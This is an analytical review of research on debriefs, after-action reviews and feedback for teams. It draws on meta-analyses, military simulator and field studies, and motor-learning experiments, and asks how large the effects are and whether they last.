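Debriefs improve performance by 25% compared with control conditions, according to a 2013 meta-analysis by Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (cited in Muñoz et al., 2022). The meta-analysis pooled 46 samples from 31 studies, covering 2,136 teams and individuals, and found an average effect size (d) of 0.67. If scores follow a normal distribution, the average debriefed team scores higher than about 75% of teams without a debrief.

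The "25%" is the distance from the 50th percentile to the 75th, and the other percentages in the meta-analysis fit the same conversion from d. It does not mean that scores rose by a quarter. If undebriefed teams average 50 points with a standard deviation of 10, a d of 0.67 adds 6.7 points, a rise of 13%. On a scale where teams differ less, the same d could be a rise of 3%. A manager who reads that debriefs improve performance by "20% to 25%" will probably expect a quarter more output, which the data don't support.

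Only 17 of the 46 samples behind the 0.67 had a comparison group that went without the debrief. The other 29 measured the same people or teams before and after, so their gains include the effect of practice. The averages were similar, 0.72 with a comparison group and 0.63 without. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli took this as a sign that the debriefed teams had not simply been better to begin with.

The lack of larger effects in the before-and-after studies doesn't show that practice hardly matters, because the two kinds of study may have used different tasks and people. Students who have never seen a tank simulator can gain much more from one more repetition than an experienced resuscitation team can, and the averages don't show how the two kinds of study differed in this respect.

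Three samples also had very large effects, with d between 2.8 and 4.7. At 4.7, nearly every debriefed participant would outscore nearly everyone else, which is hard to believe of an 18-minute conversation. Without these three samples, the overall average falls to 0.54. Among the 15 remaining samples with a comparison group, the average is 0.52, which is the 2013 analysis's closest estimate of the gain specific to feedback.

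The same three samples affect the comparison between teams and individuals. Team debriefs averaged 0.66, about the same as the 0.71 for individual ones. But the ten samples that scored each team as a whole averaged 1.20, while the six that scored team members separately averaged 0.41. The psychologists plausibly explain this gap by saying that a team debrief deals mainly with teamwork, so its effect should appear most clearly in team scores. However, two of the three enormous effects are among those ten samples. The other eight, with 144 teams in total, average 0.55, close to the 0.57 for individual debriefs without their own outlier.

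*A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review (or Debrief)* (Keiser and Arthur, 2021) drew on a larger pool of research, including seven more years of studies. It combined 61 studies with 915 teams and 3,499 individuals and found an average effect size (d) of 0.79, which would put the average participant at about the 79th percentile of the comparison scores.

This figure covers more than performance, so it should not be read as an upward correction of the earlier one. QIC-WD's *After-Action Reviews* (2021), a research summary for child-welfare agencies, lists the outcomes as attitudes such as satisfaction and confidence, knowledge, processes such as communication, and task performance. Satisfaction and confidence can rise without performance improving. In the 2013 data, studies that relied on someone's judgement of performance averaged 1.07, while studies with objective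 measures averaged 0.58. An average that includes satisfaction will therefore tend to overstate how much debriefs improve performance.

QIC-WD reports one difference between teams and individuals. Teams gained more from reviews they led themselves, while individuals gained more from reviews led by an expert. Keiser and Arthur (2022) followed up in *A meta-analysis of task and training characteristics* by examining which tasks and training arrangements strengthen or weaken the effect of reviews. This is useful for designing a review, but they took it as given that reviews have an effect.

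Pooling also hides much variation. An evidence summary from ACU, an Australian university, rates the 2013 analysis as modest in quality because its studies varied in rigour and their results differed widely. Some reviews had no measurable effect. Cradick (2014), in *Examining the Effectiveness of the After Action Review*, tested after-action reviews with online and face-to-face student discussion groups and found them "overall ineffective at improving performance outcomes". That result is in a master's thesis, which is easy to overlook. Of the 31 studies in the 2013 analysis, 29 came from published work, although a check in the analysis found no sign that null results were missing.

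All of these averages describe short-term effects. Participants in the 2013 samples averaged about three debriefs, usually in simulations. The two psychologists concluded by calling for research beyond "immediate learning and performance". Muñoz et al. note that few studies have measured anything after training ended.

### 123 tank crews in one sitting

A single experiment with proper controls can show how practice and review add up over time, which an average can't. Jarrett (2012), in *The Comparative Effectiveness of After-Action Reviews in Co-located and Distributed Team Training*, put 492 students into 123 teams of four and had each team command two tanks in a simulator for about five hours. Each tank had a gunner and a commander who also drove. In each mission, the team had at most ten minutes to destroy ten enemy tanks on the way to a target. Each kill earned 5 points, and crossing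 certain lines and reaching the target earned more. Destroying a tank on their own side lost the team 50 points. The best teams in each group won small cash prizes.

There were three sessions with two scored missions in each. Nobody had a review until the first session was over, so it serves as the "before" score. After that, Jarrett assigned the teams at random to one of three treatments:

- Some teams had no review and spent the break on a task unrelated to tanks.
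- Some had a ten-minute review from memory.
- Some had a ten-minute review with a recording of the mission, which they could pause, rewind and watch from either side.

The reviewing teams compared what they had intended with what happened, discussed which of their actions helped or hurt, and set goals for the next mission. They had done this twice before the scored missions of the second session and four times before those of the third. Every team could see its own score after each mission, so the unreviewed teams also had outcome feedback, and the reviews added only the discussion of how the score came about.

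In about half the teams, both crews sat together in one laboratory. In the rest, the two crews were in separate buildings and talked over headsets. The table gives each group's average score and how much more it gained than the unreviewed teams in the same setting.

| Group | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Feedback-specific gain by session 2 | Feedback-specific gain by session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
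| Together, no review | 28.3 | 31.7 | 33.5 | – | – |
| Together, review from memory | 28.2 | 35.8 | 41.4 | 4.2 | 8.0 |
| Together, review with recording | 28.4 | 36.6 | 41.3 | 4.8 | 7.7 |
| Apart, no review | 29.2 | 36.3 | 39.1 | – | – |
| Apart, review from memory | 25.7 | 35.9 | 40.6 | 3.1 | 5.0 |
| Apart, review with recording | 28.0 | 38.1 | 41.1 | 3.0 | 3.2 |

Every group improved, but more slowly after the second session. Across both settings, the reviewed teams gained 13.5 points by the end and the unreviewed teams gained 7.4. The gain from feedback was therefore about 6 points, a little more than one extra enemy tank per mission. It had been about 4 points in the second session, so the later reviews seem to have helped too, though less than the first ones.

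Jarrett found a significant difference between reviewed and unreviewed teams, which grew significantly over the sessions and reached d = 0.48 by the third. When planning the experiment, he had expected 1.12, the average from an earlier meta-analysis of only 15 samples. An effect less than half as large is still worth having, but the gap is a reason to be cautious about averages from small studies. One weakness is that he tested each outcome separately even though a combined test of all the outcomes across the six groups was not significant.

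The unreviewed teams also show how badly a before-and-after study can mislead. Those that sat together spent their breaks on something other than a debrief, yet their scores still rose. Dividing that rise by the typical spread of their scores gives a d of about 0.66, almost exactly the average effect of a debrief in the 2013 meta-analysis. For the unreviewed teams that worked apart, d is about 1.2. Some of this rise was not due to practice alone, because the first practice mission gave every team suggested routes.

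### Did reviews work only for teams in the same room?

The final d was 0.72 for teams that sat together and a non-significant 0.19 for teams that worked apart. This may mean that people need to be face to face for a review to work, and Jarrett had expected something similar.

The scores don't fit that reading very well. All four reviewed groups finished between 40.6 and 41.4, whether their members worked together or apart. The difference was between the two groups without a review, where the teams working apart gained nearly twice as much as the teams in one room. There is no obvious reason why unreviewed teams did better when they were split between two buildings. Having to say everything over a headset may have made them explain themselves more clearly, but the teams in one room also used headsets during missions.

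On the final scores, reviewed teams led unreviewed teams by 7.8 points when working together and 1.8 when working apart. The 6.0-point difference between those leads has a standard error of about 3.8, so it may be due to chance, and the experiment can't establish that the setting matters. Averaged across the two settings, the lead is 4.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 to 8.5. These calculations use the raw averages. Jarrett's own tests also adjusted for the number of men on each team, because teams with more men scored higher. The adjustment matters most for the teams working apart, where about 61% of the reviewed students were men, compared with 50% of the unreviewed ones, so the effect of review there may be smaller than 1.8 points.

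The reviewed teams did no better than the others on a 30-question test of facts about the simulator, so the reviews probably didn't work by filling gaps in their knowledge. They did report more confidence in their team and more cohesion. Either could have raised their simulator scores or followed from them, since all the teams knew how they were doing.

The reviewed teams may also have learned the battlefield. All six scored missions used the same map, so a team that spent ten minutes working out where the enemy had fired from had an advantage on the next mission that it would not have had on a different map. The unreviewed teams saw the map just as often but had no time set aside to discuss it. The 6 points are therefore good evidence that reviews helped teams improve at this mission, but much weaker evidence that reviews made them better tank crews.

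### Casualty care in Army squads

*A Team Training Field Research Study* (Johnston, Phillips and colleagues, 2019) tested a training programme for US Army infantry squads that must treat their wounded while still fighting. Of the eight squads, each with a medic, four trained for three and a half days and ended with three live scenarios in a mock village, with role players and simulated explosions and bleeding wounds. The other four trained for one day and went through only the last two of those scenarios.

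Observers used a checklist of actions a squad should take when someone is hit, such as reporting the casualty to the squad leader and returning fire. In the first scenario that both groups faced, the squads with the longer training completed 55% of these actions and the others completed 40%. In the second, the figures were 78% and 38%. These differences are large and concern behaviour that could save a life, but they come from seven squads, because one of the four with the longer training missed the last scenario.

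Both groups had a review after each scenario, so the study compared two kinds of review rather than feedback with practice alone. In the standard version, a lieutenant led a discussion of tactics. In the new version, specialists who had watched the scenario also discussed the squad's teamwork, casualty care and handling of stress, and the soldiers then set goals for the next mission. This was fairly rich process feedback, and it may well have helped.

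But the squads that received it also had two mornings of classes, hands-on practice with tourniquets and other equipment, and two exercises in a computer model of the village where they would later be tested. They then had an extra live scenario in the village, during which an observer stopped the action to coach them. The other four squads would presumably have improved too if they had spent three days on casualty care without feedback. More soldiers in the programme than in the other squads reported previous first-aid training, and Johnston and colleagues could not assign squads at random. They also did not measure casualty care before the training, so improvement cannot be calculated.

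The scoring may also have favoured the trained squads. After each scenario, the observer conferred with the casualty-care instructors before completing the checklist, and later corrected it from recordings. Another measure was a count of good behaviours during the review. One item was whether the discussion followed the four dimensions of teamwork taught in the programme, and squads that had not taken the programme were unlikely to score well on it.

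The four squads with a day's training did no more of the casualty-care actions in their second scenario than in their first, despite a standard review in between. The scenarios came in a fixed order, so the second may have been harder. Soldiers in both groups still rated their squad's performance higher the second time, and Johnston and colleagues found no difference between the groups in these ratings. As with the battalion staffs, the participants' sense of progress was a poor guide to their actual progress.

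### Newer trials

*A systematic review of technology in the after-action review (or debrief)* (Keiser, 2024) covered 91 empirical studies, but it examined how after-action reviews use technology rather than how they compare with practice alone. More studies will help with that comparison only if they include teams that practise without a review, which two recent pilots in medicine did not.

In *Effective debriefings in the clinical setting*, Seelandt, Schneider and colleagues (2024) observed anaesthesia teams at a Swiss hospital during two inductions, the step in which a patient is put to sleep. Each team used an app to debrief itself between the two. Because the pilot had no comparison group, it could show whether busy clinicians will use an app, but not whether the app helps teams improve more than practice alone.

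*Facilitator-guided vs self-guided debriefing in immersive virtual reality paediatric emergency training*, a randomised pilot from 2026, has a stronger design but compares two kinds of debrief, not debriefing with practice alone. Teamwork scores rose significantly in both groups, by 1.2 points with a facilitator and 1.4 without. Because both groups practised and debriefed, the trial can't show how much either kind of debrief added to practice. Participants with a facilitator thought their debriefing was more effective, although their teamwork had improved no more than the others'.

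### What an outside critic adds

A short-term gain of about half a standard deviation is fairly well supported. The controlled samples in the 2013 analysis average 0.52 without the outliers, and the effect in Jarrett's randomised teams was 0.48. A gain of that size puts the average reviewed team at roughly the 70th percentile of teams that only practised, after just ten or twenty minutes of conversation.

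That gain came from debriefs, however, and a debrief need not include a critic. The 2013 analysis counted only reviews in which participants worked out some of the lessons for themselves, so it excluded studies in which a coach simply told people how to improve. Teams whose members only pooled their own impressions qualified. The averages therefore don't measure the effect of the old umpire's lecture, and they combine teams that heard from an observer with teams that heard only from each other.

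Jarrett's experiment is some evidence that the conversation matters more than the extra information. Teams that watched recordings of their battles saw things they could not have known, including the enemy's view, yet they improved no more than teams that relied on memory. But a good observer also points out which moments mattered, which a recording doesn't do, and Jarrett's facilitators did not take on that role. They kept time, made sure the teams followed the steps in order, and offered no opinion of how they had fought.

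## Which kinds of critique help a team, and which do nothing or harm?

Debriefs help on average, but feedback in general often makes performance worse. *The effects of feedback interventions on performance*, a 1996 meta-analysis by the psychologists Kluger and DeNisi, combined 607 effect sizes from research going back to the start of the twentieth century. Feedback improved performance by an average d of 0.41, well below the 0.67 that the 2013 meta-analysis found for debriefs, but performance was worse with feedback in more than a third of the comparisons.

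Even if feedback always helped, a few results would be negative by chance. The 607 effects come from 23,663 observations, or about 39 each. If every effect had come from comparing two equal groups with 39 observations in total, and the true effect had always been 0.41, about 10% of the results would have been negative. But Kluger and DeNisi concluded that sampling error could not explain the negative effects.

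CEBMa's *REA Feedback Main Findings*, a review of evidence for managers, reports that the meta-analysis covered 131 controlled studies with 12,652 participants. The average study therefore supplied four or five effects, and one harmful scheme could be counted several times, so the results don't show that a third of feedback schemes do harm.

Kluger and DeNisi found no evidence that news of failure and news of success affect performance differently on average. *The effect of negative feedback on motivation*, a later meta-analysis of 79 studies, found that negative feedback lowered people's intrinsic motivation and sense of competence compared with positive feedback, but the effect was much smaller compared with neutral feedback or none. Reporting a failure to a team therefore probably lowers its motivation only a little compared with staying silent.

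Kluger and DeNisi explain their results by where feedback directs attention. A person at work can attend to the details of the task, to how hard he is trying, or to himself, and feedback becomes less effective as it moves his attention towards himself. The intelligence officer who knew about the unguarded bridge will think about his log if the observer tells him that the report sat there for an hour. If he hears instead that he let the battalion down, he will think about his reputation, and perhaps about how to defend it. Praise can have the same drawback, because telling an officer that he is a natural teaches him nothing he can use in the next battle.

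This theory is plausible but has only moderate support. Kluger and DeNisi called it preliminary, and they tested it by comparing studies. Those whose feedback drew attention to the self may have differed in other ways too. The theory also concerns one person's attention, whereas feedback to a team can also shift attention from the task to how the members get on.

### Talking about the team instead of the task

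In process consultation, an outsider sits with a group and comments on how its members relate to each other, for example who interrupts, who gives way, and whose suggestions the others ignore. Kaplan argued in 1979 that nobody had shown it to raise task performance, which leaves open whether it does. A year earlier, Lipshitz and Sherwood had reported an experiment in which analysing the group's process helped whether or not a consultant took part. If that result is general, much of the benefit may come from the analysis and little from the consultant. The result agrees with the tank-crew experiment described earlier, in which teams improved after reviews whose facilitators gave no opinion.

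Some evidence suggests that discussing teamwork alone is a poor use of a review. In *After Action Reviews in Teams*, Mete (2020) had 56 three-person teams make two attempts at a complex problem that required creativity. Between attempts, some teams reviewed only their teamwork, some only their work on the task, and some both, while the rest had a general review with no set focus. Teams that discussed both teamwork and the task improved more than teams that discussed only teamwork. To Mete's surprise, teams with a general review also improved more than the teamwork-only teams. Their members shared information and backed each other up more than members of teams that reviewed both topics.

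A team can cooperate well on a bad design, and a review restricted to cooperation will miss the problem. In a general review, members can go straight to whatever they think went wrong. All of Mete's teams had some kind of review, though, so the experiment can't show that any of them improved more than they would have from practice alone. Its rankings of the kinds of review are also rough, because each kind had only about 14 teams.

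### Navy teams and an expert's list of teamwork

A study of U.S. Navy command and control teams seems to suggest the opposite. In *Guided team self-correction* (2008), Smith-Jentsch and colleagues worked out a model of what expert teams do and organised debriefs around it. The facilitator takes the team through a few parts of teamwork, such as exchanging information and backing each other up, and asks for an example of each that went well and one that went badly. The members then discuss what the bad example led to, or could have led to, and how to prevent it.

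The Navy more often debriefs an exercise in chronological order, which leaves the team less to do and can hide patterns. If a staff loses one report at nine o'clock and another at eleven, a chronological debrief treats the losses as separate incidents. A debrief grouped by topic covers both under information exchange, and someone may notice that both reports went through the same officer.

In the first of two studies, with 25 teams, the guided debriefs gave members a more accurate understanding of teamwork. In the second, with 13 teams, they improved both teamwork and results. The second finding is more important because it includes results, and because some improvement in understanding the expert model was to be expected after the debriefs had taught it.

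However, the study had only thirteen teams. With six in one group and seven in the other, a simple two-tailed comparison reaches significance only if the groups differ by about 1.2 standard deviations. A study this small will usually miss an effect of realistic size and tend to exaggerate any it finds. The guided debriefs also involved more participation than the usual ones, so those teams may have gained from talking more rather than from the expert's list.

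The Navy results and Mete's are compatible if what matters is how closely the discussion is tied to the work. The Navy's headings were about teamwork, but under each one the members had to describe incidents from the exercise they had just finished, which is quite different from asking people how well they get on.

### Marine squad leaders

An instructor can also divide a decision into steps and tell the learner which one failed. Carroll, Padron and colleagues (2015), in *Effectiveness of Process Level Feedback at Training Tactical Decision Making*, used the four steps of a military model: observe, orient, decide and act. A squad leader can miss a clue, misread it, understand it but choose badly, or choose well but carry out the choice badly. After each scenario, the instructor reported the mission's result and then went through these steps for each decision, pointing out what the learner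 had missed and suggesting how to do better. He finished with the step that had gone worst overall.

Carroll and colleagues first tested detailed feedback on 42 young men who worked alone in a combat simulator. Only one had formal military training. Some received the feedback, while the others were told only the outcome. Decision scores rose significantly more with the detailed feedback (p ≈ 0.03). But the score was based on the same four-step checklist that the feedback explained, and some of the difference is probably because the other men never saw it. They spent their classroom time learning to sort casualties by urgency, which didn't help with the test.

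The field study took place on a Marine Corps course for experienced squad leaders. The table shows how the 30 sergeants spent their simulator training.

| Number of Marines | Led a squad in the simulator | Feedback | Wore physiological sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Yes | Detailed, on each step of the decision | Yes |
| 10 | No | None on their own decisions | No |
| 8 | Yes | The course's usual feedback | Yes |
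| 7 | Yes | The course's usual feedback | No |

Before and after the training, all of them took a written test in which they rated possible responses to tactical problems. The five who had received detailed feedback improved most, but their lead over the eight who had worn sensors and received the usual feedback was not statistically significant, which is unsurprising with so few people. Each of the five had led only one scenario, so they had received detailed feedback only once.

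The sensors made a clearer difference than the feedback did. The eight Marines who wore them improved more than the seven who trained the same way without them (p = 0.05). Carroll and colleagues had included the seven to check for such an effect and were surprised by its size. They suggested that the sensors made the Marines curious, or worried that the instructors would notice if they were bored. This is a problem for any study of outside critique, because a critic also watches people closely and takes an interest in them. Unless someone watches the comparison team just as closely, some of the improvement credited to the critic's advice may come from his attention.

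Two weeks later, the Marines went on live exercises. By then the instructors had chosen squad leaders only from the group trained with detailed feedback, so its effects could not be compared with those of the usual feedback. Three men who had received the detailed feedback themselves scored one level higher, on a five-level scale of expertise, than four who had only followed orders in the simulator. The difference was not significant. Carroll and colleagues took it as a sign that the benefits of the feedback persisted, but the three men had also practiced leading, which could explain the difference just as well.

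### Criticising one member at a time

*The analysis of collective orientation and process feedback in relation to coordination* (Hagemann, Rieth and Klasmeier, 2024) compared feedback to a whole team with separate feedback to each member. In the experiment, 142 pairs of students fought simulated forest fires. Each student controlled a fire engine. One also controlled a tanker that refilled both engines, and the other a vehicle that cleared firebreaks. They communicated by text chat, so an engine could easily run out of water because nobody had told the student controlling the tanker where it was.

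Each pair fought four fires of increasing difficulty and received feedback after each one. Some pairs heard about their team and individual results, some heard how they had worked as a team, and the rest heard how each member had worked. The experimenter ticked statements on a prepared list and read them out, and the students repeated them in their own words.

Because the fires became harder, a team that improved might only keep its score steady. Pairs that heard about their results did this, with an estimated trend over the four fires of 0.08 (95% interval −0.21 to 0.35). Pairs that heard how they had worked as a team had a trend of −0.19, which was also compatible with no change. Only pairs whose members received separate comments on their work clearly declined, with a trend of −0.49 (95% interval −0.76 to −0.19).

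Hagemann and colleagues concluded that individual process feedback may hinder teams whose members depend on each other. This fits the attention theory fairly well, since a driver thinking about his own firebreaks may forget to ask where the water is. But the evidence only partly supports the conclusion. The decline in pairs given individual feedback was clearly worse than the trend for pairs told about their results, but not clearly worse than the trend for pairs told how they had worked as a team, where the gap of 0.3 has a margin of error of roughly 0.4. The fitted trends also put the pairs given individual feedback slightly ahead on the first fire, before anyone had received feedback, so part of their decline may be regression to the mean.

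The experiment also had no group without feedback. Hagemann and colleagues point to an earlier experiment with the same four scenarios, in which similar students received no feedback and also got worse. By that comparison, individual criticism had no effect and the other kinds of feedback helped. But the comparison is between separate experiments and has the same weakness as the Army's comparison of its two sets of battalions.

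Giving the whole team process feedback had no advantage over giving it only the results. The wording may be one reason. In one prepared statement, the experimenter told a pair that it hadn't shared information about its vehicles very well and should "try to do better," without mentioning which message was missing or when to send it. The students also had no debrief in which to work that out, since they only repeated the statements the experimenter read.

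### Automated tutors for teams

A computer can point out a team's mistakes as they happen, which a human observer usually can't do. Automated tutors of this kind have existed since the late 1990s, when the U.S. Navy's Advanced Embedded Training System began to monitor air-defence trainees' key presses, speech and eye movements. The system corrected individuals immediately, while a human trainer reviewed the team as a whole.

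*Analysis of Communication, Team Situational Awareness, and Feedback* (Ouverson, Ostrander and colleagues, 2021) describes a later tutor for pairs of lookouts on a virtual rooftop. When an enemy ran from one half of the village to the other, the first lookout had to announce him, and the second had to acknowledge the message and then confirm seeing the enemy. The tutor had limited influence on performance, though feedback about acknowledging messages reduced errors in that step. The lookouts' ratings of their own performance matched the tutor's assessment better with feedback on the team's work than with individual feedback or none.

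Ouverson and colleagues then extended the task to 37 teams of three. In some teams everyone saw all the feedback, and in others each person saw only their own. The researchers expected public feedback to help members understand the whole team's situation better, but it made no significant difference to that understanding or to communication. The clearest result was that communication improved with experience of the task and of one's own role. The experiment compared only two ways of delivering feedback, so it doesn't rule out that the tutor helped.

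A tutor that comments on every error can also overload people in a fast task. Ouverson and colleagues cite earlier work in which too many messages harmed learners' performance. A human critic who waits until after the battle avoids this problem, but by then the team may have forgotten what it was thinking when it made its mistakes.

### When talking about strategy pays

Any critique takes time from the work, and the experiment in *Effects of Task Performance Strategies on Group Performance Effectiveness* (Hackman, Weiss and Brousseau, 1974) shows when it is worth that time. Yale students were paid to assemble electrical components in groups of four. Each component had a price, and each group tried to produce as much value as it could in 35 minutes. Nobody told the students that one component, a receptacle with a wire, earned more per minute than the others.

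In half of the 36 groups, every member had the same order list. In the other half, the lists differed, so nobody could see the whole order alone. One member might have an order for eight of a component that was not on another member's list. The researchers also told some groups to spend the first five minutes planning and others to start work at once, and gave the rest no such instruction. There were six groups for each combination of list type and planning condition.

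| Average value produced in 35 minutes | Told to plan first | Told to start at once | No instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members had different lists | $37.75 | $34.59 | $32.97 |
| Members had the same list | $32.42 | $38.70 | $31.64 |

Planning increased the value of what groups produced when their members had different lists, and reduced it when they had the same one. Planning took five minutes, a seventh of the groups' time. With identical lists, the planners learned nothing useful in those minutes and then produced correctly wired components at almost the same rate as the groups that started at once, $0.92 a minute compared with $0.90. With different lists, the planners produced $1.23 a minute and the groups that started at once $0.80, which more than made up for the lost time.

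These averages are uncertain because each cell had only six groups. The reversal between the two tasks was significant only in a one-tailed test, and the two-tailed p-value would be about 0.07. The pattern is probably real, though, because Hackman and colleagues had predicted it and a separate test of production rates was significant.

The experiment also shows why a group may need an outsider even when it has all the necessary information. Groups given no instruction almost never discussed strategy, including those that would have benefited from it. In an earlier study, Hackman and a colleague found only 143 remarks about strategy in transcripts from 100 groups of three, and 36 of the transcripts had none. Members tend to assume that they all know how to do the job, and when someone does mention strategy, it is often to get a colleague to conform.

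Groups told to plan reported 70 problems with the task or with each other, compared with 34 in the groups that started at once and 31 in those given no instruction. But the planning groups also enjoyed working together more. A critic who judges a session by how smoothly it went could therefore stop a useful argument.

The students planned before they started, and nobody criticised their work, so this is evidence about planning, which a critique can prompt, and not about critique itself. It does suggest that once a group has compared its lists and found the best component, another five minutes on the same subject will probably help less than the first five. A new critique is more likely to help when the task has changed, or when members again know things that the others need.

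### Does a better process bring better results?

Correcting a team's process may not improve its results, though critics usually assume it will. Smy, Cahillane and colleagues (2021) studied 16 newly formed British military teams training for a field-gun competition. Experienced instructors coached the teams for a week in a historic gun drill and in teamwork, ending with a timed run. Ratings of teamwork rose on every dimension, most on members' shared understanding of roles and strategy. But the teams whose teamwork had developed most did not do reliably better in the timed run.

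With only sixteen teams, a correlation would need to reach about 0.5 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate but useful one. The study also had no uncoached teams, so it can't show how much of the improvement in teamwork came from the instructors. Still, a critic who watched only the teamwork would have thought the week a success for every team, and those ratings would have been little help in predicting which gun crew was fastest.

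In Olmstead's battalion staffs, by contrast, good handling of information was closely correlated with mission success. The difference between the tasks may explain this. A battle staff has to put together facts that different officers hold, like students with different order lists. A gun crew repeats a fixed drill in which each person's job is known in advance. Once everyone has learned the drill, speed probably depends more on strength, skill and repetition, so better discussion can do little to improve it.

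Critique of a process can fail to improve it even when the process matters for the result. Among the firefighting pairs, those whose engines spent less time without water saved more of the forest and its buildings, so coordination mattered. But Hagemann and colleagues found no difference in coordination between the kinds of feedback.

### How critique could improve a team's work

Helpful critique probably works in part by improving a team's shared understanding of who does what and who needs to know what. The guided Navy debriefs improved members' understanding of teamwork, and the students who compared their order lists could see what the whole group had to build. But better shared understanding may not be enough. It was what improved most in the field-gun teams, yet improvement in teamwork didn't predict their final times.

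Critique may also help a team detect its errors earlier. Suppose the battalion staff that lost the report about the bridge now requires each company to acknowledge every intelligence report. The next time a report is lost, the staff will notice the missing acknowledgement within minutes, instead of finding out when the enemy has crossed. The closest evidence comes from the rooftop lookouts, because feedback reduced their errors in acknowledging messages. None of these studies measured how soon a team noticed its mistakes, so earlier detection is a reasonable inference that researchers have yet to test properly.

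The best-supported explanation for how critique helps is that it gives the team a specific change to try next time. In early trials, Hackman and colleagues only asked groups to discuss their strategy, and most could not or would not do it. Some started assembling components and said they could discuss strategy as they went, but they rarely did. The instruction worked once the researchers gave each group a sheet with three steps: agree on a goal, exchange the information needed to reach it, and decide how to proceed.

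Telling a group to start work at once was also a specific change, and on the simple task it produced the highest output. Groups whose instruction did not suit their task still produced slightly more than groups with no instruction, although that difference could be due to chance. Extra effort may explain part of the difference, because groups given either instruction reported being more motivated.

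## Does the improvement last after the critic leaves?

There is little evidence on whether teams keep their gains from critique after the critic leaves. Researchers have often tested individuals after feedback stopped, mostly on simple hand movements, with mixed results. Work teams followed for nearly two years kept their gains, but they were still receiving feedback reports.

### Why scores during training can mislead

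Jarrett and the Army's researchers ran their final team tests shortly after a review or conference, so those scores reflect both what the teams had learned and the feedback they had just heard.

When a rifle instructor tells a recruit that his shot went left, the recruit aims further right and his next shot lands closer. He may have learned to shoot better, or he may only have followed the correction. In battle nobody calls out his errors, and smoke or dust may hide where his shots land. Schmidt and Shapiro (1988), in *Optimizing Feedback Utilization in Motor Skill Training*, used marksmanship to explain to the Army why the difference matters. They define learning as a fairly permanent change in what someone can do, and measuring it requires a retention test. They thought almost all earlier experiments on feedback and movement had overlooked this difference.

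Schmidt had already published a stronger claim with Salmoni and Walter in 1984. Their guidance hypothesis holds that frequent feedback raises scores while learners receive it but can lower them once it stops, because learners come to rely on it. In *Effects of physical guidance and knowledge of results on motor learning*, Winstein, Pohl and Lewthwaite describe feedback as helpful when learners use it to reduce their errors but harmful when they rely on it.

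Someone who hears the result of every attempt has little reason to judge his own performance. He may also change something each time, even when the last error was bad luck, and never settle into a steady way of doing the task. If the same is true of teams, a critic who attends every exercise could leave behind a staff that has excellent scores but can't notice when it loses a report.

### An experiment with a delayed test

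Schmidt and Shapiro asked 72 students to move a slide along a track in exactly one second, reversing direction twice on the way. Each student practised 140 times. The experimenter plotted the times on a graph and showed it to some students after every attempt, and to others after every 5, 10 or 15. The graph covered every attempt in the set, so the students who waited got the same information later. Everyone made 30 attempts without feedback ten minutes after practice, and 30 more two days later.

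The table gives the average error in thousandths of a second. The error is how far a student's typical time was from one second, in either direction.

| Attempts before each graph | Error during practice | Error two days later, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.3 | 50.6 |
| 5 | 31.8 | In between |
| 10 | 48.4 | In between |
| 15 | 52.1 | 25.6 |

An instructor who looked only at practice would have shown the graph after every attempt. Ten minutes later the groups no longer differed significantly, and after two days their order had reversed. (One sentence of the report attaches the two delayed figures to the wrong groups, but its discussion makes the direction clear.)

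Schmidt and Shapiro suspected that waiting for the graph had taught students to sense their own errors. The students who had waited longest became more accurate during the delayed test without any feedback, while those who had seen the graph most often tended to drift. To check this, the researchers asked other students to guess their own times before hearing them. They report some support for the idea across these experiments, though in the first one guessing made no significant difference ten minutes after practice.

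The evidence for this seemingly dramatic reversal is thin. The test statistic for the delayed errors was 2.8, just above the threshold for significance of about 2.75. Schmidt and Shapiro compared the groups' errors and consistency on both tests, and this was the only significant difference among the four comparisons. In another of their experiments, 48 students heard their times after every attempt or after every third attempt. Those who heard them less often did slightly better two days later, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

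Earlier studies had found larger benefits from less frequent feedback. But some of them gave every participant ten pieces of feedback, so people who got it after every tenth attempt practised ten times as much as people who got it after every attempt. The extra practice could explain why they remembered more.

### What later research found

Reviewers who pooled the experiments have had trouble finding the reversal predicted by the guidance hypothesis, which textbooks on movement have taught as a basic principle. Marschall, Bund and Wiemeyer (2007) could not confirm it in general, and found it only with particular laboratory tasks, extensive practice, and learning that adjusted one feature of a movement, such as its timing.

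*Meta-analysis of reduced relative feedback frequency effect on motor learning and performance* (McKay, Hussien and colleagues, 2021) combined 61 papers with 2,228 participants and found no significant effect of less frequent feedback during practice, soon afterwards or at a delayed test. *Meta-analysis of reduced feedback frequency experiments fails to detect significant change* found that less frequent feedback gave a benefit of 0.21 standard deviations at delayed tests and 0.06 at immediate ones. The difference is in the direction the hypothesis predicts, but it is small and could easily be chance (p = 0.47). This second meta-analysis probably draws on many of the same experiments as the first, and only 37 of its 74 eligible studies supplied usable data.

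These null results don't refute the hypothesis either. McKay and colleagues judged the experiments severely underpowered. The experiments they pooled averaged about 30 people per comparison, and with 15 in each group, an experiment can reliably detect only a difference of about one standard deviation or more. Most of these studies could have missed a moderate benefit from less frequent feedback.

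Critique could still produce lasting improvement even if the guidance effect were well established, because these experiments compared frequent feedback with less frequent feedback. In practice, the effect would suggest critiquing a team less often as it improves and having its members say what went wrong before the critic does. Both are easy to try, and Army facilitators already do something close to the second.

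Nearly all of this evidence also concerns one person learning one movement. A student can't easily feel that he was a twentieth of a second late, so he depends on someone else's measurement, whereas a battalion staff can see for itself that the enemy has crossed the bridge. But a staff can rely on a critic in ways that the student can't. If a controller asks every afternoon whether the reports have gone out, he is doing part of the staff's job, which may go undone after he leaves.

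### What teams forget, and what leaves with a member

People generally forget procedures faster than continuous skills such as steering, and they remember better if they kept training after their first correct attempt. Checklists help because they leave less to remember. Passing on an intelligence report is a procedure, so staff who learned it from a single critique will probably forget it fairly soon unless they write the step down.

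Retention is harder to measure in a real unit than in a laboratory, because the unit keeps working between exercises and some of its members practise the relevant skills. A good score six months after a critique may therefore reflect the work done since then as much as the critique itself.

Laboratory teams can stop practising completely. Nancy Cooke and colleagues brought command-and-control teams back after weeks without practice, some with the same members and some with new ones. They studied how a gap or a change of members affects a trained team, but did not compare critiqued teams with teams that had only practised.

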